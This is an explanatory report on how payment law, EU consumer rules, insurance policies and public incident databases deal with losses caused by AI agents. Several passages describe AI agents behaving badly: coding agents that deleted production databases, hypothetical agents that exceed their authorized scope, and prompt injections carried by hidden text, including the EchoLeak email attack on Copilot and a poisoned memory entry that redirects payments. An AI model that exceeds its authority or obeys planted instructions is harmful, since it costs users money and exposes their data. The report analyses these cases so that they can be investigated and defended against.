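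If nobody notices the mistake in time, the user can compare the order confirmation with the original instruction. Comparing them is enough to prove that the agent bought too many bottles, but not to explain why. For some purchases, 120 days may also be too short. If the period starts when the order is placed, a traveller who books in January for July could discover an impossible connection after the confirmation is gone.

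Chargeflow reported an October 2026 rule that makes cardholders responsible for a registered agent provider. The rule fits poorly with these duties, because the platform has to enforce the user's limits but the cardholder answers to the bank if the platform fails. It is consistent, though, with Regulation E, under which people who share access to an account bear the risk.

The rule probably changes less than it seems to. Visa describes its rules as governing the financial institutions that are its clients, so this one can apply to cardholders only through their contracts with their banks. Those contracts cannot take away a consumer's rights under Regulation E or raise the $50 liability limit in Regulation Z. The rule would matter most where the law is uncertain, as with apparent authority on a credit card. Because agents have no separate dispute procedure, the user still has to choose a complaint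 that fits an existing reason code. It is unclear whether a bank should now reject the complaint "I never approved this" as soon as it learns that a registered agent placed the order.

Mastercard's public Transaction Processing Rules did not mention agents in April 2026, according to FBT Gibbons. Mastercard instead set requirements through products such as Agent Pay and Agentic Tokens. A bank with a dispute over an agent's Mastercard purchase would have had to resolve it using rules on stored cards, authentication and disputes that were not written for agents. This gives the parties more to argue about, but the outcome may often be the same, since Regulations E and Z apply to both networks' cards.

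### Consent settings in the European proposal

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a draft regulation published on 11 November, would regulate how consumers give an agent authority, whereas US payment law decides after the event whether the agent had it. The Act would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and the 27 national laws that implement it, and would add new rules for digital markets. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions, and that the rules would apply only 12 months after the Act enters into force.

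Article 26 covers companies that offer consumers software able to conclude contracts for them. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, says this includes both a retailer's own shopping assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops. On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria such as a maximum price, or none, and could change the setting at any time. Dolejš's Czech trade article, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, adds that the company would have to confirm the choice on a durable medium, such as an email. When asking for approval, the agent would first have to show basic information, including the price and the seller's identity.

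The user who wanted one bottle would be fairly safe if they had chosen to confirm every contract. If they had set a maximum price, their protection would depend largely on whether it applied to each item or to the whole order. If they had chosen no confirmation, they would get a hundred bottles, and the durable record would show only that they had let the agent act alone, not that they had asked for one bottle.

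Even then, the user might not need to prove that the agent exceeded its authority. EU consumers can already withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, although they may have to pay the return postage. William Fry reports that the proposal's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, preserve consumer rights even when an agent acts with full autonomy. The user could return the bottles without anyone establishing why the agent ordered them. The traveller with the one-hour connection could not do the same, because the right of withdrawal does not cover airline tickets.

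The proposal is stricter about conflicts of interest. If the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose. That would expose the hidden deal in Riedl and Desai's example of the shopper with a $500 budget. William Fry's lawyers point out that an agent funded by subscriptions could buy without asking, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time it proposed a contract that paid a commission.

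Breaking these rules would be an unfair commercial practice, and in some cross-border cases the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. This gives platforms a reason to build the settings properly. But an agent could still misread quantities even if its platform offered all three settings and disclosed every commission. Article 26 also excludes financial services, so these safeguards would not cover an agent that took out the wrong loan.

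### The dispute with the platform

Goodwin's lawyers consider the dispute between a user and a bank "largely settled". A user who gives their credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for the result unless they told the bank that they had withdrawn permission or the bank broke its own security procedures. FBT Gibbons warns that banks have no clear guidance on how to classify a dispute when the user delegated authority but the agent may have exceeded it. Both firms expect a debit card user to lose under Regulation E, so they disagree less than they appear to. FBT Gibbons's uncertainty is largely about how bank staff should handle the complaint.

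It may not be settled whether a payment is authorized when a stranger has manipulated the agent. Regulation E protects a consumer when a thief obtains the means of access through fraud or robbery. If hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into making a payment, the thief never obtains the card, but the agent is hardly doing what the user authorized. A bank could treat the payment as a bad purchase by the user's agent or as theft by a stranger through the agent, and the comparison with an overspending relative doesn't help much in choosing between them.

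The law is far less settled on disputes between the user and the agent platform. No statute specifies who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority, so courts would have to apply general principles of contract and agency law. A platform that follows Visa's rules can probably avoid fines from the network, but Goodwin notes that a customer can still claim the platform broke its contract or exceeded its authority. According to Goodwin, the result will depend on "what the user said, what the agent understood, and what records exist".

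The cause of the error hardly matters to the bank, but it could matter a great deal here. If the agent's software turned "1" into "100", the platform would find it hard to blame the user. It would have a better defence if the user had typed "get the 100 bottle" and meant a model number. The shop might also have sold bottles only by the hundred without saying so clearly on its page. To find out which of these happened, the user needs the agent's logs, which the platform holds.

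The user with the hundred bottles has a relatively strong case, because the agent ignored a number in the instruction. A human agent who overspent like this would owe the extra $2,970. The platform might answer that it only supplied a tool, or point to terms under which it takes no part in refund decisions. The traveller's case is weaker. Goodwin's lawyers expect most arguments to concern details the user never mentioned, such as the length of a connection, since nobody can list every condition in advance. They suggest that platforms pause for approval when an order involves an unusual merchant or amount, which would have caught the bottle order but not the flight. Asking users to approve every detail would be safer still, but would make the agent less attractive.

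US regulators could make the platform's duties clearer. In August 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation E, began to reconsider who may access a consumer's financial data as their representative. One issue was whether a representative should have a fiduciary duty, meaning an obligation to put the consumer's interests first. FBT Gibbons notes that the answer will affect which AI platforms can operate as shopping agents, but will not change what counts as unauthorized under Regulation E. A fiduciary duty would be useful against a platform that steers purchases toward its commercial partners, but less clearly so against one whose agent orders the wrong quantity by mistake.

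For most users, the bank is still the easier place to complain. If a credit card user wins a chargeback over the bottles, they have no loss left to claim from the platform, and the shop has to decide whether to pursue the platform instead. Goodwin expects large merchants to use contracts to shift this risk to the platform, but smaller ones are less likely to have the bargaining power. A small shop might then have to pay a chargeback fee and return shipping on a hundred bottles, with no contract entitling it to compensation from the company whose software placed the order.

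## How insurers classify losses caused by agents

The shop with a hundred returned bottles could file an insurance claim, but the cost is probably below its deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. Insurance matters more when an agent does serious damage. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on pricing such losses, cites coding agents that deleted production databases and wiped home directories in 2025 and 2026.

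An insurer sorts a loss by line of business, trigger, cause and exclusions. The line of business is the kind of policy, such as general liability or cyber. Each policy has a trigger, the event that must happen before the insurer pays, such as an accident or a client's demand for compensation. Some policies, especially for property and crime, also limit cover to certain causes of loss, such as fire or theft. Exclusions remove some of what the policy would otherwise cover. In US courts, the policyholder generally must show that the loss fits the trigger, while the insurer must prove that an exclusion applies.

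### Three losses under four policies

A hypothetical company sells management software to gyms and runs much of it with AI agents. One agent deletes a gym's customer database while clearing out old records. Another pays a supplier $48,000 on an invoice for $4,800. A third, which answers gym members' questions, tells a member with a slipped disc to do heavy deadlifts, which puts them in hospital. The table shows how the company's insurance policies would typically apply to each loss, although the wording varies between insurers.

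| Policy | What must have happened | Deleted database | Overpaid invoice | Injured gym member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | An accident that injures someone or damages tangible property | Usually no, because data isn't tangible property | No, because the loss is purely financial | Probably yes |
| Professional or technology liability | A client demands compensation for a mistake in the company's services | Yes, if the gym makes a claim | No, because the company lost its own money | Often no, because many policies exclude bodily injury |
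| Cyber | A security breach or, in broader policies, a system failure | Possibly, under a broader policy | Usually no, without fraud | Usually no, because most policies exclude bodily injury |
| Crime | Theft or fraud | No | Only if someone tricked the agent | No |

The gym's claim for its database fits technology liability insurance best. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, describes this insurance as covering negligent acts, errors or omissions in a company's products and services. The gym has to show that the company made a mistake, but not why the agent deleted the records.

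The company's own cost of restoring the data is harder to classify. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that cyber insurers have spent years defining what counts as a hack, and that agents now raise new questions for them. An agent that deletes records using its own valid password hasn't hacked anything. If the policy also covers system failures, the claims adjuster has to decide whether a system has failed when it ran normally but did the wrong thing.

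Insurers wrote crime policies to cover losses caused by dishonest people, such as employees who steal and outsiders who forge payment instructions. An agent that misplaces a decimal point isn't dishonest, so its mistake doesn't fit these policies. The loss might fit if a supplier had hidden text in an invoice telling the agent to pay ten times the amount owed. That would be fraud, but crime policies often cover it only when it deceives an employee. Fenwick reports that some cyber insurers have confirmed that they cover fraud committed with AI, such as deepfakes. The hidden text is different because it deceives the AI rather than a person.

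The injured member's claim depends on whether the advice was an accident. A Delaware judge read that word narrowly when ruling that insurers did not have to defend Meta against several thousand lawsuits accusing its platforms of harming children (Mealey's, *Delaware Judge*, 2026). The judge found nothing in the allegations to suggest that Meta's conduct was accidental. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that Meta intended the design choices that maximized engagement, and questions why the court should treat software differently from any other product with an intentional design. The deadlift advice looks more like an ordinary accident, because nobody designed the agent to give it. But if a lawsuit accused a company of building a chatbot to keep lonely users talking, the company's insurer could use the Meta ruling to refuse cover even if the policy had no clause about AI.

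Fenwick calls the general problem "classification risk", because cover depends less on the technology than on how the claimant describes the harm. If the gym complains that the company's software destroyed its records, the claim belongs under technology liability. If it complains that the agent first copied the records to a stranger, cyber insurance may cover the claim. As with reason codes, the claimant has some control over the category, but here the description can also determine whether any insurer pays.

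### Policies that don't mention AI

The policies in the table might pay for some of these losses even if they never mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), most of insurers' exposure to agents comes from silent cover. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers, so they have a commercial interest in replacing silent cover with cover that customers pay for separately. But lawyers for policyholders describe the market similarly. In September 2026, Rosanes reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies were still silent on AI.

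Silent cover can benefit policyholders. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage*, a law firm's advice to policyholders, argues that many losses involving AI are old risks with new technology, and that traditional policies should pay for them. The gym that lost its database would have suffered the same loss if an employee had deleted it by mistake.

The disadvantages fall mostly on the insurer. Trout and colleagues explain that the insurer has not charged for the risk, and that it cannot tell which claims involve AI because they are scattered across cyber, professional and general liability. They also expect disputes, since neither party had agents in mind when signing the policy. Insurers had the same experience with cyberattacks, which older property and liability policies neither mentioned nor excluded. They eventually excluded many of those losses and sold separate cyber policies.

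### What the ISO endorsements exclude

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms that many US insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three endorsements, which are standard clauses that insurers can choose to add to a policy. The trade publication PropertyCasualty360 (2025) printed their full wording.

CG 40 47 is the broadest exclusion. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" from a general liability policy if they arise out of generative AI. Personal and advertising injury covers a list of wrongs such as libel and some copyright infringement in advertisements. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy form, which insures against harm caused by a company's products or finished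 work.

The endorsements therefore make little difference to the deleted database or the overpaid invoice, which general liability insurance would rarely have covered anyway. They matter for the injured gym member, because with CG 40 47 on its policy, the company might have to pay for its own defence and any damages. Its technology liability policy may exclude bodily injury too.

PropertyCasualty360's commentary describes the endorsements as clarifying that general liability insurance was never meant to cover generative AI risks but also says, somewhat inconsistently, that adding one will generally reduce cover. A policyholder without the endorsement could use the second claim to argue that the standard policy already covers generative AI, since otherwise there would be no cover to reduce.

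All three forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses". Such content includes, but is not limited to, text, images, audio, video and code. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by the insurance agents' association Big "I", reports that Verisk based the definition on those used by government sources and state insurance regulators. Air Canada's chatbot would probably meet the definition if it used a language model, but not if it matched keywords to scripted replies. The tribunal in Moffatt's case did not establish how the chatbot worked, so an insurer that wanted to rely on the exclusion would have to.

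The deadlift advice is text from a language model, so it clearly fits the exclusion. The fit is less clear when an agent acts without telling anyone anything. Suppose an agent sets a gym's sauna heater so high that a member is burned. The company could argue that the exclusion is about content, and that nobody was hurt by reading something. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, a law firm's note for construction companies, similarly describes the endorsement as addressing claims that arise from generative AI outputs.

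The insurer probably has the better argument if a language model runs the agent. The definition depends on what the system can do, not on what it was doing at the time, and the exclusion applies to injuries arising out of the system as well as its content. The agent also set the heater by generating a command, which is arguably a response or a piece of code. Trout and colleagues read the definition as covering both software that returns content and waits for more input and agents that plan and act. They criticize it for lumping the two together because their risks are so different.

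The words "arising out of" cause a separate problem when AI is only one cause of a loss. Suppose the sauna's thermometer was broken, and the agent turned up the heat because of a false reading. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 may apply even if AI was only one contributing factor. But courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly. According to the legal blog Policyholder Pulse, they have refused to let insurers use such phrases to exclude every claim remotely connected to the excluded conduct, and have upheld cover where the injury could have happened without that conduct. If only some claims in a lawsuit fall under an exclusion, the insurer usually has to defend the whole case.

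### Berkley's exclusion and policies that cover AI

W. R. Berkley, a US commercial insurer, has written a much broader exclusion for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies. As Jones Day quotes it, the exclusion defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, including "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments". This definition closely follows the OECD's, which governments use in policy and regulation. It clearly covers agents, but it would also cover software such as spam filters.

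Berkley's exclusion applies to actual or alleged use of AI by "any person or entity", so it may apply even if only a supplier used AI, or if the allegation turns out to be false. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), an Insurance Journal article, explains that the exclusion also applies when a policyholder fails to detect someone else's AI-generated content. Another exclusion, quoted by Dubose and Van Houten (2026) in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, applies to claims "in any way involving" generative AI, but only if the policyholder used it.

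For the gym software company, Berkley's exclusion could be more damaging than all three ISO forms. The claim over the deleted database belongs under professional liability insurance, and the exclusion would remove that coverage. Agents that work with files and payments mostly cause financial losses, which general liability insurance already doesn't cover.

The company could instead buy affirmative cover, which explicitly pays for AI losses. Trout and colleagues describe two forms: endorsements that add AI to an existing policy, often with a low limit, and separate policies with limits of up to $50 million. They call the products expensive, in short supply and often narrow.

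The policies also differ in how they describe the event. Testudo, a start-up that planned to sell through the Lloyd's of London insurance market, designed its policy around AI outputs. Big “I” says the policy covers other people's financial losses, injuries, property damage, defamation and data disclosure that result from those outputs. The gym's database raises the same question as the sauna, except that here the company would want the deletion to count as an output. The policy would probably not cover the overpaid invoice, because the company lost its own money.

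In November 2026, the US cyber insurer Cowbell announced a policy that fits what agents do more closely. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) says the policy is intended for businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that an "AI Incident" triggers the policy, which includes an agent exceeding its authorized scope or acting without required approval. Inaccurate or unsafe outputs and manipulation by an attacker also count. The policy covers the business's own losses and claims by others, so on this description all three of the gym company's losses could qualify, subject to limits and exclusions.

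The card networks' reason codes had no category for an agent that "exceeds its authorized scope." To use this category, the company and its insurer will have to establish what the agent was allowed to do. If the agent was allowed to use the deletion tool, the company may have to rely on another part of the definition, such as unsafe output.

Coverage under some affirmative policies may depend on the cause of the loss in a less helpful way. Three model developers supply most of the models behind business agents, so one defect could affect thousands of policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend excluding losses from failures in the developer's model, such as outages and hallucinations (false outputs presented as fact). They admit that without proper logs, it is often impossible to tell a hallucination from the policyholder's own configuration error. If the gym company's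 policy had such an exclusion, the company could be insured against its own mistakes with the agent but not against failures in the developer's model.

Insurers also have a reason to ask whether many losses share a cause. Suppose a faulty update makes the agent delete the databases of 40 gyms, each of which claims $30,000. The company's policy applies a $25,000 deductible and a $1 million limit to each loss. The insurer pays $200,000 if it counts 40 losses, at $5,000 each, and the full $1 million if it counts a single loss of $1.2 million. The clauses that determine how losses are counted are notoriously difficult, and billions of dollars once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should specify whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

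### How many insurers have adopted the exclusions

US insurers must usually file new policy wording with state regulators. Trout and colleagues report that regulators have approved over 80% of AI exclusion forms so far, and that Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance, like Berkley, have filed their own versions. Approval allows insurers to add the exclusion to policies but doesn't require them to. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO endorsements at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

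Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force in August 2026. The title of a September article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL (commercial general liability) policies*, is consistent with that figure. A few thousand is a small number in a country where businesses hold millions of such policies, although the true total may be higher. Testudo's co-founder, whose company sells replacement coverage, predicted much wider use. Big “I” quotes him as saying that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately.

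The number may rise as policies come up for renewal, usually yearly. A partner at the law firm Clyde & Co says in *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* that the 2026 renewals will give the first real indication. But insurers have reasons to hesitate, since customers who use AI every day may go to a competitor with fewer exclusions. John Doyle, who runs the large insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

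### Whether exclusions reward people for leaving AI out

If an exclusion applies only to AI, a policyholder seems better off describing a loss as something else. The gym company might report that "a maintenance process deleted the records" and leave out that an agent ran it. *The New AI Coverage Fight*, a client alert from the law firm Shumaker, explains that this incentive arises because businesses think about insurance in terms of the harm, but a broad exclusion could give the insurer an argument against coverage whenever AI appears anywhere in the facts.

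No published claim or court ruling appears to show a policyholder doing this. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that no leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret the exclusions. In December, *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) still described the fights over coverage as "coming". The incentive is an inference from the wording, though a reasonable one.

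Other exclusions give it some support. In a liability case, the injured person writes the complaint and wants the insurer to pay, because the defendant may have little money. Liability insurance covers negligence more readily than assault, so when a bouncer beats someone up, plaintiffs' lawyers sometimes accuse the bar of negligent supervision. ISO anticipated this. The assault and battery exclusion it introduced alongside the AI endorsements expressly applies to negligent hiring, training, supervision and monitoring of the person who committed the assault.

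The AI endorsements contain no such list. The injured gym member could claim that the company negligently failed to have a trainer check the advice, without mentioning that generative AI wrote it. The insurer would answer that the injury arose out of generative AI, however the claim is worded. But the company's lawyers could point out that ISO knew how to exclude negligent supervision, since it did so for assault and human trafficking in the same set of endorsements but did not do so for AI.

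Policyholders and plaintiffs have several reasons not to leave AI out when they describe a loss. A policyholder has to cooperate with the insurer's investigation, and could lose its cover or face a fraud charge if it lied about the agent. Plaintiffs may need to mention AI to explain what the company did wrong. A company with Cowbell's policy would want the insurer to classify its loss as an AI incident. So far, plaintiffs seem willing to mention AI. Insurance Journal cites a Gallagher study that found a 978% increase in AI-related lawsuits from 2021 to 2025. But all of those years came before the ISO exclusions took effect, and many of the cases concerned patents, copyright and privacy, so one can't infer from the increase how people will describe an injury once the exclusions are common.

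### Codes without a place for agents

Insurers also assign statistical codes to their business and use the resulting statistics to set prices. Verisk, which collects such data from many insurers, gives commercial property losses a type-of-loss code. One option, "all other", covers broken glass, some mold damage, collapse under the weight of snow, and losses with mixed causes. A Verisk brochure on property insurance data lists fields for location, construction and cause of loss, but none for AI. Liability claims fall under a different statistical plan, so they may have different codes.

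Lloyd's requires its insurers to give every policy at least one risk code. It announced six new codes for 2027 in *Risk Codes Guidance and Mapping Notes* (Lloyd's, 2026), and AI appears in only one of them. Code GZ, "Digital Assets mining", covers physical loss of or damage to powerful computers used to mine cryptocurrency or to train and run large language models. None of the new codes is for losses caused by what a model does, so a policy for agents would presumably go under an existing code, such as one for cyber or professional liability.

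Lloyd's is sensibly slow to add codes, because each change means work for every insurer in the market. It adds one only when it considers the code essential for oversight or when the market broadly agrees on a request. The codes also classify policies rather than claims, so even a new code for AI insurance would not identify the claim over the gym's database among those on an ordinary technology liability policy.

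### Pricing without a claims history

Insurers normally set prices by looking at how often similar policyholders have made claims and how much those claims cost. Xu and colleagues state in their 2026 paper that closed claim histories for AI agents "do not yet exist". Insurers may still have paid for agents' mistakes. Under silent cover, an insurer would probably record a payment for the deleted database as a technology liability claim, with nothing to distinguish it from one caused by an employee's error.

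Xu and colleagues propose to estimate losses from an agent's activity logs instead. They score each action partly by how irreversible it is, so an agent that only reads files gets a score of zero. They then combine the scores with details of the customer and the policy:

expected payout = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the probability of a claim, v measures how far the log ties the loss to the agent, and ρ is the share of the loss that the customer keeps. E is the average over possible losses of size S, D is the deductible, and C is the policy limit. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the agent deletes a database, which would cost $150,000. With a $25,000 deductible and a $100,000 limit, the insurer would pay at most $100,000. If v is 0.8 and the customer keeps 10%, the expected payout is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $100,000, or $1,440.

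The 2% in this calculation has to be estimated from data. Xu and colleagues use 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real logs from coding agents. They also use 10,037 incidents from VCDB, a public database of cybersecurity incidents, to check that their categories cover the ways companies lose money. Cyber incidents can help estimate the cost of a lost database, which may be about the same whether a hacker or an agent deleted it. But they are a poor guide to how often agents delete databases, because hackers choose their victims, while agents make mistakes wherever people use them.

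In the simulated portfolio, the method reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. But the researchers' own rules also determined the losses, so this result doesn't test the method against real claims. Experts who checked 300 of the loss labels accepted 295 unchanged, which makes the rules look plausible. On 5,000 real coding logs, the risk score reached 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A score at that level would give an insurer some information about risk, but not enough to predict reliably which agent will delete a database.

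Insurers have managed with little data before. Trout and colleagues note that early nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in about 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report from the period estimated one in 20,000 years. Those insurers employed engineers who inspected the plants. Agents are much more numerous than reactors and change within months, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to test them regularly and use the results to set prices. They also recommend a shared database of incidents, partly because claims can take years to settle. The new affirmative policies may help fill it, since an insurer that sells cover for AI incidents at least has to record which claims involved AI.

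## What public incident databases record about agents

Public databases of AI incidents already exist, but their creators built them for researchers and policymakers, not insurers. An outsider who wants to know why an agent deleted a gym's customer records might look there first.

### How a news story becomes a record

The AI Incident Database covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. Most records begin when someone submits a news article, and human editors then decide whether it describes an incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database. Of the database's 5,866 submissions, 123 named people made 4,932.

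The OECD's monitor relies on software instead. A news platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models label each cluster as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly have led to harm) or neither. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. The software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a story about a lawsuit can be recorded as a new incident months after the original event. The researchers also searched for US chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

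Two other collections are widely used. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository contains cases that its editors select by hand from public sources. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify cases in the AI Incident Database and collects none of its own.

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel that a failure must pass through to reach any of these collections. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and tell others, and the database must then pick up the report and accept it. This resembles the path from injury to dispute that Felstiner and colleagues described, and most cases probably drop out here too. The shopper with the wrong water filter returns it, and no journalist writes about the mistake. The deletion of the gym's database is more likely to be recorded, because dramatic events that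 clearly involve AI attract coverage, especially in English.

Editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. If a faulty update makes an agent order the wrong parts for 500 shoppers, the database could record one incident or 500. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the field's unsettled questions. Editors at the AI Incident Database have proposed recording repeats as "variants" of a known incident if they share its causes, harms and AI systems. But news reports often lack the technical details needed to tell whether two failures had the same cause.

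### Many codes for harm, few for agents

The AI Incident Database hosts several classification systems because its founders assumed that reasonable people would classify the same incident differently. Its *List of taxonomies* contains three, all contributed by outside groups or researchers.

The CSET taxonomy, named after Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is mainly about harm. Annotators record whether the harm was tangible, meaning an observable injury, loss or damage, and whether it has happened or might still happen. The gym's case would probably count as tangible harm. Annotators also note the sector, the place and the people affected, and an optional part of the taxonomy covers how autonomous the system was.

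The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers the causes of AI incidents. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor explain how annotators try to identify causes that news reports don't give. Annotators start with the system's goal, which is nearly always clear. They then infer the technology and the technical failure from earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal and from their own expertise. They mark each label as "known" or "potential".

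In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his caption, "good morning", as "attack them". The system's goal was clearly translation, and a news report mentioned neural networks. Annotators compared the case with other translation errors, such as gender bias in Google Translate, and chose "distributional bias" and "limited training data" as failure causes. These guesses are sensible, but they come from outside the company and can influence later ones, because annotators consult earlier labels. When Pittaras and McGregor had covered about 12% of the database, roughly half of the labels were only "potential".

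Annotating incidents is slow. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported that, of more than 750 incidents, annotators had applied the CSET taxonomy to 214 and the GMF taxonomy to 188.

The MIT tracker covers the whole database. Its software records whether a human or an AI caused the incident, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. It also assigns one of seven risk domains and rates the severity of the harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes a version of the data with 30 severity ratings per incident, with direct, indirect and inferred ratings for each of ten kinds of harm. The largest domain was malicious actors, with 567 incidents. "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", where the gym's case would probably fall, had 314.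 The gym's record would have no field for whether the agent had permission to delete anything.

The table below adapts a comparison from *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026). "Not required" means the main form has no compulsory field for the details, though a description may include them.

| Collection | Source of records | Main codes | How the agent failed |
|---|---|---|---|
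| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, checked by editors | Harm and sector, sometimes technical cause | Optional fields for autonomy and cause |
| OECD monitor | News clusters, sorted by language models | Harm, severity, people affected, location | Not required |
| AIAAIC | Public sources, selected by hand | Risk, harm, sector, system, governance | Not required |
| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database, classified by language models | Risk domain, intent, severity | Not required |

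Concentrating on harm makes sense because news articles usually describe who was hurt, and policymakers need that information. But it can make different failures look the same. Paeth and colleagues mention accidents involving the same model of car, where one car braked unexpectedly on a highway and another misidentified a stop sign. The reports often lack technical details that would distinguish such cases.

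The OECD does recognise that these details matter. Its proposed template for incident reports includes questions about how autonomous the system was and whether several systems interacted, as Sidhu and colleagues note. But the monitor gets its records from news articles rather than completed templates.

### Which logs reveal which cause

Ezell and colleagues distinguish three kinds of cause: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. In their example, an agent sends a user's private information to a stranger because of a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent will read. Poor filtering of the agent's inputs is a system factor, and the malicious web page containing the instructions is a contextual one. The agent's failure to treat the hidden text as untrustworthy would be a cognitive error. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ.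 The developer can improve the filter, while the company that runs the agent can block the page.

Ezell and colleagues also match each kind of cause to the evidence that could reveal it.

| Kind of cause | In the example | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System | The software did not filter out the hidden text | Standing instructions, scaffolding logs, technical documentation, records of updates |
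| Contextual | The web page contained hostile instructions | The user's request, the pages the agent read, its tools and their permissions, versions and errors |
| Cognitive | The agent followed the instructions | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

Ezell and colleagues define cognitive errors as observable flaws in behaviour, so an investigator can identify one without assuming that the agent thinks like a person. These errors may be the hardest of the three types of cause to establish, because no evidence on their list is useful only for cognitive errors. The written reasoning and the record of actions can help with all three, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always show how it reached its decision.

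Ezell and colleagues tried the framework on EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers discovered in 2025. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the problem after the researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's safeguards had missed the email, but not how those safeguards worked. They also couldn't tell whether the model had failed to identify the instructions as malicious or had identified them and followed them anyway. Better detection might solve the first problem but not the second. To answer these questions, they would have needed the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the details of Microsoft's repair.

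There are often good reasons not to publish such evidence. The logs may include private messages or trade secrets, and some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no logs.

Causes are easier to find when the evidence is public. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examines 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects, using both the bug reports and the code changes that fixed them. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats, at 28%, and changes in software the agent depended on, at 21.9%. These percentages probably don't apply to agent failures in general. The researchers selected problems that programmers had reported and closed, which favours causes that a code change can fix over poor judgment by the model.

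### Sequences of steps and hidden attackers

Agents often fail over a long sequence of reasoning, tool use and changes to memory, whereas a simpler AI system may fail in a single exchange. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on input from 23 experts, therefore concludes that an incident report should describe the whole sequence.

Suppose an agent reads a fraudulent email on Monday and saves false bank details for a supplier to its memory. On Friday it uses those details to pay a genuine invoice. Friday's log shows that the agent used its stored details, so the payment looks like a clerical error. An investigator can trace the payment to the email only if the company recorded what the agent wrote to its memory and when it read those details back.

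Pustozerova and colleagues want reports to distinguish what an agent could do from what it did, including which tools it used, how autonomously it acted and which other agents it called on. An agent may have access to a deletion tool without using it, or may be designed to ask for approval but run in a product where the user has turned approvals off. In one of their examples, an agent writes code that exposes private data, and a human approves it. In another, the user has authorised the agent to run continuously, so nobody reviews its insecure code. The harm could be the same, but a person had a chance to stop it only in the first case. The researchers also want reports to record who gave the agent its task and whose identity it used for each action.

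The facts people ask for also depend on whether they treat the event as a safety or a security incident. Safety means protecting people from the AI system, so people writing a safety report typically start with the harm and ask what the system did. Security means protecting the system from attackers, so people writing a security report ask who attacked it, what weakness the attacker used and how to fix it. The victim is then usually the company that operates the system.

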